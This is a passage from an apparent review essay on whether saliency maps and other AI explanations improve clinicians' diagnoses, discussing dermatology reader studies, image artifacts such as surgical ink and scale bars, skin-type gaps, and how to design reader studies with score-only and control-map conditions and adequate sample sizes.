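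Expertise alone does not explain how often readers changed their minds. The reporting radiographers almost never did, while the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study often did, though both groups were experts. The radiographers recorded a diagnosis before seeing any AI output, which may have made them reluctant to abandon it, whereas the radiologists saw the AI's result while reading. The radiographers also only reported whether they would change their minds, and many limb fractures are easier to see than an early lung cancer. But recording a diagnosis first does not fully prevent switching, because the students also did this and still switched.

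There is also little evidence that marks save time. Physicians were faster with boxes than with example images, but that experiment had no group without an explanation. In *Fool Me Once?*, participants took 36.0 seconds per film with the suggestion alone and 39.6 seconds with a map. They may have spent some of the extra time studying the map, since the researchers asked them to rate how useful each explanation was. An extra 3.6 seconds per film would add six minutes a day for a radiologist who reads 100 films.

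## Evidence from dermatology

A radiologist may have to search a whole film for a nodule, but a dermatologist usually knows which mole worries her before she photographs it. She uses a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light, so the mole fills much of the image. A saliency map that highlights the mole points to what she is already looking at. She has to decide whether to cut it out, and that depends on whether the features inside it suggest melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, or a nevus, a harmless mole.

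Dermoscopic features of a mole include the network of brown lines, streaks at the edge, the colors and the border. They lie close together or overlap, and the cells of a saliency map are too large to separate them. Suppose a dermoscopic image shows 14 mm of skin on each side, and the model reduces its input of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell then covers 2 by 2 mm. A mole 7 mm across covers about ten cells, while a dot of pigment can be a tenth of a millimeter wide.

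Like asymmetry, some other features depend on arrangement. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) lists the criteria that its system uses. Streaks at the edge count toward melanoma if they cover only part of the mole's circumference, and toward a nevus if they go all the way around. A highlighted patch over a few streaks is therefore compatible with either diagnosis.

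Saliency maps are still the usual way to explain a model's output in dermatology. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen used images to explain the model's output, and seven of those used Grad-CAM.

*Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* reports that maps, especially Grad-CAM maps, agreed significantly with the features dermatologists use to diagnose melanoma. This agreement makes the maps plausible, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful. Agreement is also easy to get when the lesion is large. The Dice coefficient, a common measure of agreement, is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. If a dermatologist marks a feature that covers a quarter of the mole, a map that colors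 the whole mole has a Dice coefficient of 2 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40, without picking out any feature. Chanda and colleagues measured 0.39 for the Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary skin classifier.

### Explanations that name the feature

If a saliency map highlights the lower left of a mole, the dermatologist will look there. If she finds a suspicious feature, she will probably assume the model used it, although the map shows only where the model's evidence was, not what it was. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap and warn that it invites confirmation bias.

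In one study, fourteen dermatologists who knew the correct diagnoses marked the relevant features on 3,611 dermoscopic images. A network learned to predict these features instead of the diagnosis, and the system reported melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma features. It then displayed the names of the features and outlined the regions where it had detected them.

The outlines came from Grad-CAM, but the team had trained the network to produce maps that matched the dermatologists' marks. It minimized the loss

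$$L = L_C + 10\,L_A$$

where $L_C$ measures errors in the predicted features and $L_A$ is one minus the average Dice overlap between the maps and the marks. With this training, the overlap with regions marked by other clinicians rose from 0.39 to 0.48. Results for these outlines therefore don't carry over to a map that a vendor computes from a finished classifier.

The team then tested the system with 116 clinicians, who diagnosed dermoscopic images on their own, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. The table gives their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and how often they agreed with the AI.

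| | No AI | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis alone clearly improved clinicians' accuracy. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by another 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. However, it significantly increased their confidence in their own diagnoses, by about 12%, and their trust in the AI, by about 18%.

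Clinicians trusted the model's predictions about equally whether its confidence was high or low, although the display showed them the difference. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average trust was 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. A hospital that chose a product by how much its doctors trusted it would still have counted this explanation a success.

Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often after seeing its explanations. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose by 4.8 points, but this could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). We would still expect such an increase if well-worded explanations persuade people whether or not the diagnosis is right. The explanations and the model's confidence first appeared together, so either could have caused these changes.

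Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more accuracy from the explanations, perhaps because they were better able to check whether a named feature was there. But clinicians rarely choose the same features for a given image. The average Dice overlap was 0.28 between two clinicians' lists of features and 0.27 between a clinician's list and the AI's.

### The eye-tracking study

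A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found that dermatologists were more accurate on average when the AI's diagnosis came with explanations. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, eight melanomas and eight nevi, with the AI's diagnosis alone. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with explanations added. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

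With eight images of each kind, one more correct answer raises a dermatologist's balanced accuracy by 6.25 percentage points. The gain of 2.8 points therefore amounts to slightly less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. The gain was statistically significant overall and among the 51 who took part by webcam, but not among the 25 tested on site.

The team suggests several reasons why this study found a gain when the 2024 study had not. The model was more accurate, the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, and the display showed only the explanation that the model was most confident in. The earlier display had shown every feature the model predicted, including doubtful ones. If the shorter display made the difference, developers should be more selective about what they show.

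The result could have other causes because the dermatologists always saw the explanations second. They might have remembered some of the images or been more attentive in the second round. The team doubts that memory mattered much and cites research showing that physicians are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before, though that research used radiology images. Showing half the dermatologists the explanations first would have settled the question.

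Balanced accuracy also combines two errors with very different consequences, so the gain could mean that dermatologists missed fewer melanomas or that they would have removed fewer harmless moles. In a clinic, where most moles are harmless, a small change in specificity affects many more patients than it did in a set of eight melanomas and eight nevi.

The eye tracker counted *fixations*, moments when the gaze rests on one point. Dermatologists made more of them when they disagreed with the AI:

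| | Agreed with the AI | Disagreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis alone | 14.2 fixations | 19.6 fixations |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 fixations | 22.7 fixations |

Dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that they don't dismiss it without a closer look. However, an ambiguous mole could cause both the disagreement and the extra looking. The explanations added two or three fixations per case, which is unsurprising because they put more on the screen. In cases where the AI was wrong, there was no significant difference between the rounds with and without explanations, so there is no sign that the explanations prompted extra scrutiny where it was most needed.

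More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, probably because they recognize patterns faster. But the number of fixations can't show whether a dermatologist was examining the mole, checking the outlined region or reading the text. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking doesn't reveal why a person looks at something, and suggest adding questionnaires or asking participants to think aloud.

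Neither study shows that a saliency map alone is sufficient. Every explanation paired a region with a named feature, and no group saw the region without the name. The 2024 paper notes that its results apply only to the combination. A dermatologist who reads "grey patterns" beside an outline can look for grey and reject the claim if there isn't any, but with only the outline she has no claim to check.

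### How dermatologists treat right and wrong advice

An AI's predictions can improve clinicians' accuracy even without a saliency map. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 raters, most of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, to sort images into seven diagnoses. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the model's probability for each diagnosis. It did not improve when they saw only the probability of malignancy, or when the software showed similar images with known diagnoses. Raters took 16.5 seconds with the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and increasingly ignored the similar images.

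In a further experiment with 155 raters, the team altered some of the probabilities to favor a random wrong diagnosis. The median gain of 9.5% with the real probabilities became a median loss of 6.3% with the altered ones, and experts were vulnerable too. As in radiology, a wrong answer misled people even though nothing was marked on the image.

Over-reliance is one way to lose accuracy, but it may not be the main one among practicing dermatologists. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025) describes a web experiment with 223 dermatologists who had an average of 15 years' experience. Each judged 24 sets of lesion images as benign or malignant and could revise their judgment after seeing advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong.

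The team used two measures of whether people rely on advice appropriately:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer. It was 10.0%, or 139 of 1,384 cases.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who was right at first kept that answer against wrong advice. It was 85.6%, or 487 of 569 cases.

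The advice led dermatologists to correct 139 wrong diagnoses and to change 82 correct ones to wrong ones. The net gain of 57 is about 1% of the 5,352 judgments, which matches the average improvement that Küper and colleagues report. In 1,245 cases, a dermatologist who was wrong received correct advice but did not take it.

Overall, the dermatologists relied on correct advice slightly more than on wrong advice. But when the advice contradicted them, they abandoned a correct answer 14% of the time and a wrong answer only 10% of the time. The two groups of cases involved different images, so these rates don't prove that the dermatologists couldn't tell good advice from bad. They do suggest that a useful explanation would have to be more convincing when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Making the AI more persuasive in general would lead dermatologists to accept some of the 1,245 corrections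 they missed, but also to abandon more correct diagnoses.

More experienced dermatologists were less likely to rely on the advice, and people who generally trust technology relied on it more. The same saliency map could therefore affect a resident and a senior consultant differently. The experiment tested advice, not maps, so it can't show how large that difference would be.

### A map that led to better teaching

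Tschandl and his colleagues also found a use for saliency maps beyond judging single predictions. They knew from earlier work that AI was much better than human experts at diagnosing pigmented actinic keratoses, brown patches that are caused by years of sun exposure and can develop into cancer. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler explain that they suspected experts were concentrating on the lesion and overlooking the skin around it.

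The researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for every image in the training set and divided the average value per pixel in the background by the average in the lesion. The ratio was 0.48 when the model predicted actinic keratosis and 0.32 for its other predictions. This difference emerged only from comparing thousands of maps. A dermatologist looking at one map would hardly have noticed it, because the lesion was usually brighter than the background even for keratoses.

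The maps couldn't show what the model had detected in the surrounding skin. Medical knowledge suggested sun damage, since the sunlight that causes actinic keratoses also harms the skin around them. To find out whether this clue would help people, the team gave 189 medical students a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy and a test of 25 images. A lecturer then told them to look for sun damage around the lesion, and they took the test again.

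Correct diagnoses of actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and correct diagnoses overall rose from 55.2% to 59.1%. The students saw the same images both times, and no control group repeated the test without the clue, but practice alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Six of the 25 images showed keratoses, and the improvement on those images accounts for about 3.6 of the 3.9 points gained overall. If practice had been responsible, the other diagnoses should have improved too. If the students had merely guessed "keratosis" more often, their accuracy on the other images would probably have fallen.

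The students learned to diagnose better, although they saw no map during the test. They would have benefited even if the model had been responding to something other than sun damage. The map only had to suggest a clue that the researchers could check separately, so it didn't have to be right about any one patient.

The result also means that color beyond the lesion is not always a reason to distrust a prediction, since the skin around an actinic keratosis is part of the evidence. Chanda and colleagues (2024) treated attention outside the lesion as a sign that a classifier had learned false associations, but they were studying melanomas and nevi, and saw nothing in the surrounding skin that would help tell the two apart. A reader therefore needs to know the diagnosis before deciding that a highlighted background is a mistake.

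### Surgical ink, scale bars and counterfactual images

Some backgrounds are misleading. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so ink may be more common in training images of melanoma. Winkler, Fink and Toberer (2019), in *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested a network that already had European certification as a medical device. They photographed 130 lesions (107 nevi and 23 melanomas) with and without ink, and cropped the ink out of the marked images.

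Ink markings on the skin raised the network's melanoma scores. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019), specificity fell significantly, meaning the network labeled more harmless moles as melanoma. Saliency maps made from plain gradients also linked the false positives to the blue markings. The paired photographs are much better evidence of the ink's effect than the maps, because only the ink differed between photographs of the same mole.

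Here a saliency map might help with an individual decision. If it highlights ink on the skin, the dermatologist can wipe the ink off, take another photograph, and compare the two scores to see whether the ink mattered. This check takes a minute and doesn't require an operation. However, an instruction never to photograph inked skin would prevent the same error without a map, so a reader study would have to compare the two approaches.

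Scale bars, the small rulers that software adds to an image, can impair a network's performance even more. Winkler, Sies and colleagues found that four kinds of scale bar reduced a network's specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network classified every benign lesion as a melanoma. A saliency map can highlight ink and scale bars because they have a specific location in the image. But if the highlighted patch covers both the ink and a suspicious border, the dermatologist can't tell which of them raised the score.

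Counterfactual images can separate features that share a location. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used them to audit five skin classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and physicians described the changes in the images in medical terms. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports that researchers or consumers were using the five classifiers.

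*New Paper in Nature Biomedical Engineering* (2024), a notice from the University of Washington, reports that the classifiers relied on many of the same characteristics as dermatologists, such as patterns of pigment, but sometimes also on medically irrelevant ones. A saliency map could not have established that the classifiers relied on pigment patterns, because it would have highlighted the mole whichever of its features they used. With a counterfactual, a physician can see the brown network become irregular while the outline stays the same.

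Counterfactuals can also reveal shortcuts that affect the whole image. If a classifier gives higher melanoma scores to photographs with a bluish tint, a series of counterfactuals with rising scores would become steadily bluer. As with chest radiographs, the generative model may change things the classifier ignores. The method also needs several images per finding and physicians who can describe what they see, so it suits an audit better than a busy clinic.

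### Darker skin and ordinary photographs

Most of this evidence comes from pale skin. Dermatologists classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I, which always burns in the sun, to type VI, the darkest. About four fifths of the test images that Tschandl and colleagues drew on came from Vienna, where patients mostly had types I to III, and a practice in Queensland, where patients had types I or II. In the part of the study where dermatologists reconsidered their own past cases, 1.2% of patients had type IV skin and none had type V or VI.

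Newer studies have the same gap. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* took place entirely in Germany, and its researchers caution that skin types V and VI were underrepresented. Both studies by Chanda's team used HAM10000, the image collection that Tschandl's team had used to train its network.

In people with dark skin, a larger share of melanomas occurs on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, where the skin's ridges give pigment a different pattern. A classifier trained on few such images may respond to the ridges themselves, and a dermatologist who learned to read its saliency maps on pale skin would have little basis for recognizing the error. The sun damage that helped the students is also less common and harder to see on dark skin.

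Ordinary photographs are another weakness. In one part of Tschandl's study, patients took their own dermoscopic pictures at home. The network correctly diagnosed only 53.9% of the pictures that were of poor quality or showed kinds of lesions it had not been trained on, compared with 76.2% of the rest. Across all the pictures, it identified 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer, none of whom had melanoma, at a specificity of 59.2%. Stanford University's *Roxana Daneshjou lands cover of Nature Biomedical Engineering* notes that the counterfactual audit covered clinical photographs as well as dermoscopic images, so there is at least some evidence about what classifiers use in clinical photographs.

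The framing of a photograph limits what a saliency map can reveal. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* used photographs that showed so little of the surrounding skin that it was hard to judge sun damage or compare the lesion with others nearby. A map of such a close-up could not highlight the sun damage that Tschandl's students learned to look for, or show that a lesion is an "ugly duckling" that looks different from the patient's other moles.

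Saliency maps might work better on a wide photograph of a patient's back. If the photograph showed forty moles, a highlighted patch over one would show the dermatologist which to examine first, much as a patch on a chest film directs a radiologist to a possible nodule. The experiments by Chanda's and Tschandl's teams didn't test this, because they used dermoscopic images of single lesions that someone had already picked out.

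## Designing a study that shows a map reduces a specific error

No experiment could refute a vendor's claim that its saliency maps help doctors diagnose pneumothorax, because the claim doesn't specify which doctors, which pneumothoraces, or what the maps are better than. Two claims specific enough to test are "residents miss fewer small pneumothoraces with the score and the map than with the score alone" and "radiologists accept fewer false nodule flags when they see the map".

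To test the claim about pneumothoraces, researchers need films of patients with small pneumothoraces, and to test the claim about nodules, they need nodule-free films that the model has wrongly flagged. Since a map can reduce one error while increasing another, researchers should choose one error in advance as the main result and count the opposite error as a possible harm.

### Four ways to read a film

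The FDA researchers' framework, *Evaluating Explainability*, suggests measuring usefulness by having clinicians do a task with and without the explanation. What they see when the explanation is missing determines what the study can show. A full design has four conditions:

| Condition | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The film |
| Score only | The film and the model's score or flag |
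| Real map | The film, the score and the saliency map |
| Control map | The film, the score and a map that looks normal but carries no information about this patient |

Comparing reading with the score and the real map to reading with the score alone isolates the effect of adding a map. If researchers compare the real map only with unaided reading, they also credit the map with any improvement due to the score. In the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons described earlier, most of the improvement came from the prediction alone.

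That comparison doesn't show that the map's content matters, because any colored patch might make a reader look at the film for longer or make the software seem more authoritative. A control map has the same colors and takes as long to look at, so any difference between readers' results with the real map and with the control map must come from what the patch marks.

The table gives four possible results for the share of false flags that readers accept.

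| Score only | Real map | Control map | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 30% | The content of the real map helps |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | Any map helps, perhaps by slowing the reader down |
| 30% | 40% | 40% | Any map makes the flag more persuasive |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | The control map misleads, and the real map adds nothing |

The last row shows why a control map can't replace the score-only condition. A study that compared only the two maps would find a 10-point advantage for the real one, although readers would have done equally well with no map.

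A good control map has to look real, and readers would recognize random blotches as fake. Researchers could instead use the map of another patient for whom the model flagged the same finding, after aligning the two chest images. For a pleural effusion, the area highlighted on that map will often be in roughly the right place. The comparison then tests what a buyer needs to know, whether the real map gives readers any information beyond where effusions usually are.

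When the finding is a nodule, the borrowed patch will usually fall on normal lung. A reader who notices this may start to distrust the real maps. Researchers can limit this problem by showing each reader only one kind of map and asking afterwards whether the maps seemed odd. Since the films come from an archive, the deception can't harm a patient, and the researchers can explain it at the end.

None of the saliency-map studies in this section included a control map. The closest precedent is a trial of a detector that marks suspected polyps on live colonoscopy video. *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the detector with a sham system in 962 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 34% of patients with the detector and 28% with the sham. The trial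 did not test saliency maps, but it shows that a sham comparison is possible with real patients.

### Readers and films

Most reader studies use a *multi-reader, multi-case* design, in which several readers each interpret many cases. The analysis treats both the readers and the cases as samples, because a hospital wants to know what will happen with its own radiologists and patients.

When a study has only a few readers, one of them can distort the average. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a bowel obstruction on children's abdominal radiographs. With AI assistance, their overall specificity rose by 15.9 percentage points. But one radiologist, who had started far below the others, improved by 37.6 points, while the other two gained only about 5 points on average.

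Researchers also have to decide how readers move between conditions. In a *crossover* study, each reader works under several conditions in separate sessions. Different readers follow different orders, because if everyone followed the same order, improvement from practice could look like a benefit of the last condition. A break between sessions, called a washout, gives readers time to forget the images.

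*From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* calls its design a crossover, but all readers judged the radiographs unaided first. At least a week later, they judged them again with the AI's classification and a Grad-CAM map. The gap made the radiographs harder to remember but couldn't remove the effect of practice. Because the classification and the map appeared together, the study also can't show which of them helped.

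With four conditions, researchers can avoid repeated films altogether. The table shows how 56 readers could share 160 films.

| Readers | Films 1–40 | Films 41–80 | Films 81–120 | Films 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | Unaided | Score only | Real map | Control map |
| 15–28 | Score only | Real map | Control map | Unaided |
| 29–42 | Real map | Control map | Unaided | Score only |
| 43–56 | Control map | Unaided | Score only | Real map |

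Every reader and every film is assigned to every condition, but no reader sees the same film twice. Readers 43 to 56 see control maps before real ones, while the other groups see real maps first. If readers 43 to 56 benefit less from the real maps, they may have learned from the control maps to distrust the display.

In a *sequential* study, the reader records an unaided answer and then immediately sees the AI output for the same film. This shows which answers changed and needs only one session. However, the reader also gets a second look at the film, which might correct some errors without any AI. She may also be reluctant to change an answer she has just recorded. A fair sequential study would give some readers the score without the map at the second look, and others no AI output at all.

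### Including enough AI errors

A study of false flags needs many films with false flags. If researchers choose films at random and the AI is usually right, they learn little about what happens when it is wrong. In the experiment that compared boxes with example images, each of the 220 physicians saw wrong advice on only two films.

Researchers therefore include more AI errors than would occur in a hospital, a practice called enrichment. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 12 of 40 mammograms came with a deliberately wrong AI rating. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. With only one or two wrong ratings per reader, the difference between the groups would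 have been hard to measure.

Researchers may also enrich a study with rare diagnoses. *PancDS in Real‐World Practice* tested nine radiologists on 110 pancreatic CT cases, half with cancer and half with an inflammatory mass that can resemble it. The researchers chose equal numbers to get enough cases of the inflammatory mass. Adding cases of a rare diagnosis doesn't guarantee enough AI errors, because the AI might classify nearly all of them correctly.

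A saliency-map study should use errors the model actually made. If researchers invent a false positive by adding the label "nodule" to a normal film, the map won't come from activations strong enough to trigger a real flag. It may therefore look weak or scattered, making the error easier to reject. Real false positives often have neat maps over the chest, and readers would have to judge those maps in practice.

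When researchers enrich a study with AI errors, they should report the map's effect separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. Each hospital can then combine the two effects using the AI's error rate there. An overall average isn't enough, because it depends on how many errors the researchers included.

Even the separate effects may not carry over exactly to clinical practice. A reader who sees a wrong flag every few minutes during the study soon becomes suspicious. After a month of mostly correct flags in practice, she may check less carefully, so over-reliance could be worse than in the study.

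### Counting the errors

A reported finding should count as correct only if its location is correct. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a nodule behind the left collarbone, but the map highlights two crossing ribs on the right. A reader who found nothing without the map then reports a nodule on the right. If readers are asked only whether the X-ray shows a nodule, her answer counts as a success for the map. Readers should mark the location of each finding, and the researchers should decide in advance how close a mark must be to the true location to count as correct.

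Three outcomes describe what the map does to a reader's decisions:

- **Misses corrected**: the share of findings missed without the map that the reader finds, in the right place, with it.
- **False flags rejected**: the share of the model's false flags that the reader dismisses.
- **Correct answers turned wrong**: the share of initially correct answers that the reader changes to wrong ones.

A sequential study can measure each reader's corrections and harmful changes. In the rotating design above, no reader sees the same film twice, so researchers instead compare how often readers miss findings and accept false flags in each condition.

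For studies that record a first answer, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as how often a person who initially disagrees with the AI switches when the AI is wrong. This definition leaves out cases in which a radiologist misses a cancer on her own and then sees that the AI found nothing either. A study of missed findings should include these cases, because a useful map might have led her to look again.

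Good and bad changes can cancel out when a study adds them into one score. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, gave geneticists +1 for each wrong answer they corrected, −1 for each correct answer they changed to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. A geneticist who made three changes of each kind would total 0, the same as one who ignored the AI.

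Researchers also need to check that readers aren't rejecting false flags because they reject everything. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) analyzed a dermatology task and an art task for non-experts. In the art task, people who were more accurate when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right, with a rank correlation of −0.42. The association was weaker in dermatology. A map that makes readers suspicious of every flag could therefore do well in a study that counts only rejected false flags.

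All these outcomes depend on knowing the right diagnosis. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports over-reliance of 15.6% on 50 images under the original labels, and 7.8% on the 27 unambiguous images under an independent standard. Leaving out difficult images may explain part of the drop, but the labels mattered too. Correcting the labels on five images reclassified 101 cases of apparent over-reliance as appropriate agreement, and 51 cases of apparently appropriate agreement as over-reliance. For a pneumothorax study, a CT scan taken soon after the radiograph is a much better standard than another doctor's reading of the same film.

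### How many readings the study needs

Rainey and colleagues based the size of their 2025 study on a rule of thumb of 10 to 15 participants per group, because they had no earlier studies from which to calculate it. A calculation starts from the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose readers accept 30% of false flags with the score alone, and a hospital would want the map if it lowered this to 20%. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are these two shares, the number of independent readings needed in each condition is approximately

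$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The study therefore needs 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290, readings of false flags per condition.

Readings by the same person aren't independent, since some radiologists accept most flags and others accept few. The *design effect* measures how much this increases the sample. If each reader judges $m$ false flags and $\rho$ is the correlation between her answers, it is

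$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten false flags per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the study needs about 550 readings of false flags per condition. If a quarter of the films have false flags and the AI makes no other errors, this requires about 2,200 total readings per condition. The rotating design provides 2,240, because 56 readers each read 40 films per condition.

Adding films can't make up for too few readers. If each reader works under only one condition, six readers with a correlation of 0.1 can never provide more information than 60 independent readings, however many films they read. The study would need at least 29 readers per condition to reach 290. A crossover needs fewer readers because each reader is compared with herself, but readers may still differ in how they respond to the map.

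Repeated films cause a similar problem. If all 56 readers judge the same ten false flags, the result might depend on something unusual about those ten films. The rotating design reduces this risk by including 40 false flags, but the analysis must still allow for some flags being more convincing than others.

To detect a fall from 30% to 25%, researchers would need about 1,250 independent readings per condition, more than four times as many as for a fall to 20%. The difference between a real map and a control map could easily be this small, since the control map may also make readers look more carefully. A study that finds no difference should therefore report how large a difference it could have missed.

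### Studies with a score-only group

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 51 studies and concluded that heatmaps had limited or inconclusive effects on accuracy and over-reliance. Some studies have at least made the right comparison. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 113 American radiologists to see an AI score either alone or with a heatmap. Each read 50 chest radiographs, seven of which showed a lung lesion.

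| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The gain in balanced accuracy was statistically significant, and it is some of the best evidence that a heatmap can improve on a score alone. Since the radiologists detected the same share of lesions in both groups, the gain came entirely from films without lesions. The figures imply that specificity rose from about 68% to 77%, or about four fewer false alarms per radiologist over the 43 lesion-free films.

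With the heatmap, radiologists followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the map did not help them recognize the AI's mistakes. We would expect this if the map simply made the score more persuasive. Their accuracy improved because the AI was usually right. Its reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on just five films, with two missed lesions and three false flags.

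Five films are too few to determine how heatmaps affect over-reliance. Each group made roughly 280 readings in which the AI's prediction was wrong. Even if we treat these readings as independent, the results are compatible with heatmaps causing either a 15-percentage-point drop or a slight rise in the share of AI errors that radiologists overruled. Without a control map, we also can't tell whether the benefit came from what the heatmaps marked.

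In a parallel experiment, Senoner and colleagues tested 48 factory workers who inspected circuit boards. The heatmap did help these workers reject wrong predictions, raising the share they overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%. A worker can probably see quickly whether a marked component is missing or damaged, whereas a radiologist may still be unsure about a faint opacity after looking at it closely. This difference is a good reason to test maps on the specific finding a hospital intends to use them for.

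Sümer and colleagues also randomized specialists to see AI predictions with or without saliency maps. The 31 geneticists looked for signs of genetic syndromes in 18 photographs of faces, and the AI was wrong on six. When the AI was right, the average score for changed answers was 0.190 with predictions alone and 0.146 with maps. When it was wrong, the average was −0.213 with predictions alone and −0.205 with maps. The maps therefore offered no clear protection against wrong predictions, although with 13 people in the map group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

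### The diabetic retinopathy study

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included three of the four conditions. Six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic damage in retinal photographs, first unaided, then with the AI's prediction and confidence, and then with those plus up to 12 boxes marking suspicious regions. Each task had 60 photographs, chosen so that the AI was wrong on 15.

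The network scores small overlapping patches of the photograph separately and averages the scores to make its prediction. The boxes mark the highest-scoring patches, so they are faithful by design. They didn't come from a detector or an ordinary saliency map, and results for them don't carry over to Grad-CAM maps, whose cells can depend on much of the image.

| | Unaided | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
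|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The prediction produced most of the improvement in accuracy. Adding the boxes raised accuracy by another 2.8 points, or about ten more correct answers in 360, which was not statistically significant.

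For mild disease, the relevant comparison is between the boxes and the prediction alone, and that difference of 11.6 points wasn't significant (p = 0.13). The result emphasized in the paper is that only the version with boxes was significantly better than unaided reading. The 11.6-point difference may well be real, since mild disease can consist of a few tiny lesions that are easy to overlook. A larger study could use missed mild disease as its main outcome.

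The clearest benefit of the boxes was speed. They saved 4.2 seconds per photograph compared with the prediction alone, a highly significant difference. However, the paper doesn't mention rotating the order of the tasks, so practice may have contributed. Three of the six readers were also authors who had marked lesions on photographs from the same test set.

Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the AI's errors did not harm the doctors' decisions. The experiment was too small to establish this, because the AI was wrong in only 90 readings per condition. In a separate check, two clinicians looked at 30 healthy photographs that the model had confidently called diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, but not enough for a diagnosis. A doctor who confirmed that a box contained a lesion could therefore still accept a false positive.

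An earlier retinopathy experiment compared the same three conditions using integrated gradients. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that ophthalmologists graded more accurately with the heatmaps than with predictions alone, but that assistance made them less accurate on patients without the disease. A study that reports only a single accuracy figure can miss this kind of harm.

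### Two studies that cannot credit the map

Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested the commercial product CXR-AID on chest X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Air collects differently in this position, which makes a pneumothorax harder to see. Three residents and three specialists in intensive care judged each side of the chest, then immediately looked again with the product's heatmaps.

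The study had two important strengths. CT scans taken within six hours of the radiographs provided the diagnosis, and the team reported small and large pneumothoraces separately. Residents detected 46.8% of pneumothoraces unaided and 57.3% with the heatmaps. Their sensitivity for large ones, more than 35 mm wide on CT, rose from 71.4% to 88.9%. Neither group improved significantly on small ones.

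The results therefore don't support the claim that heatmaps reduce missed small pneumothoraces. One reason is that CXR-AID detected only about 45% of them. It displays a heatmap only when it detects something, so the doctors had no heatmap for the rest.

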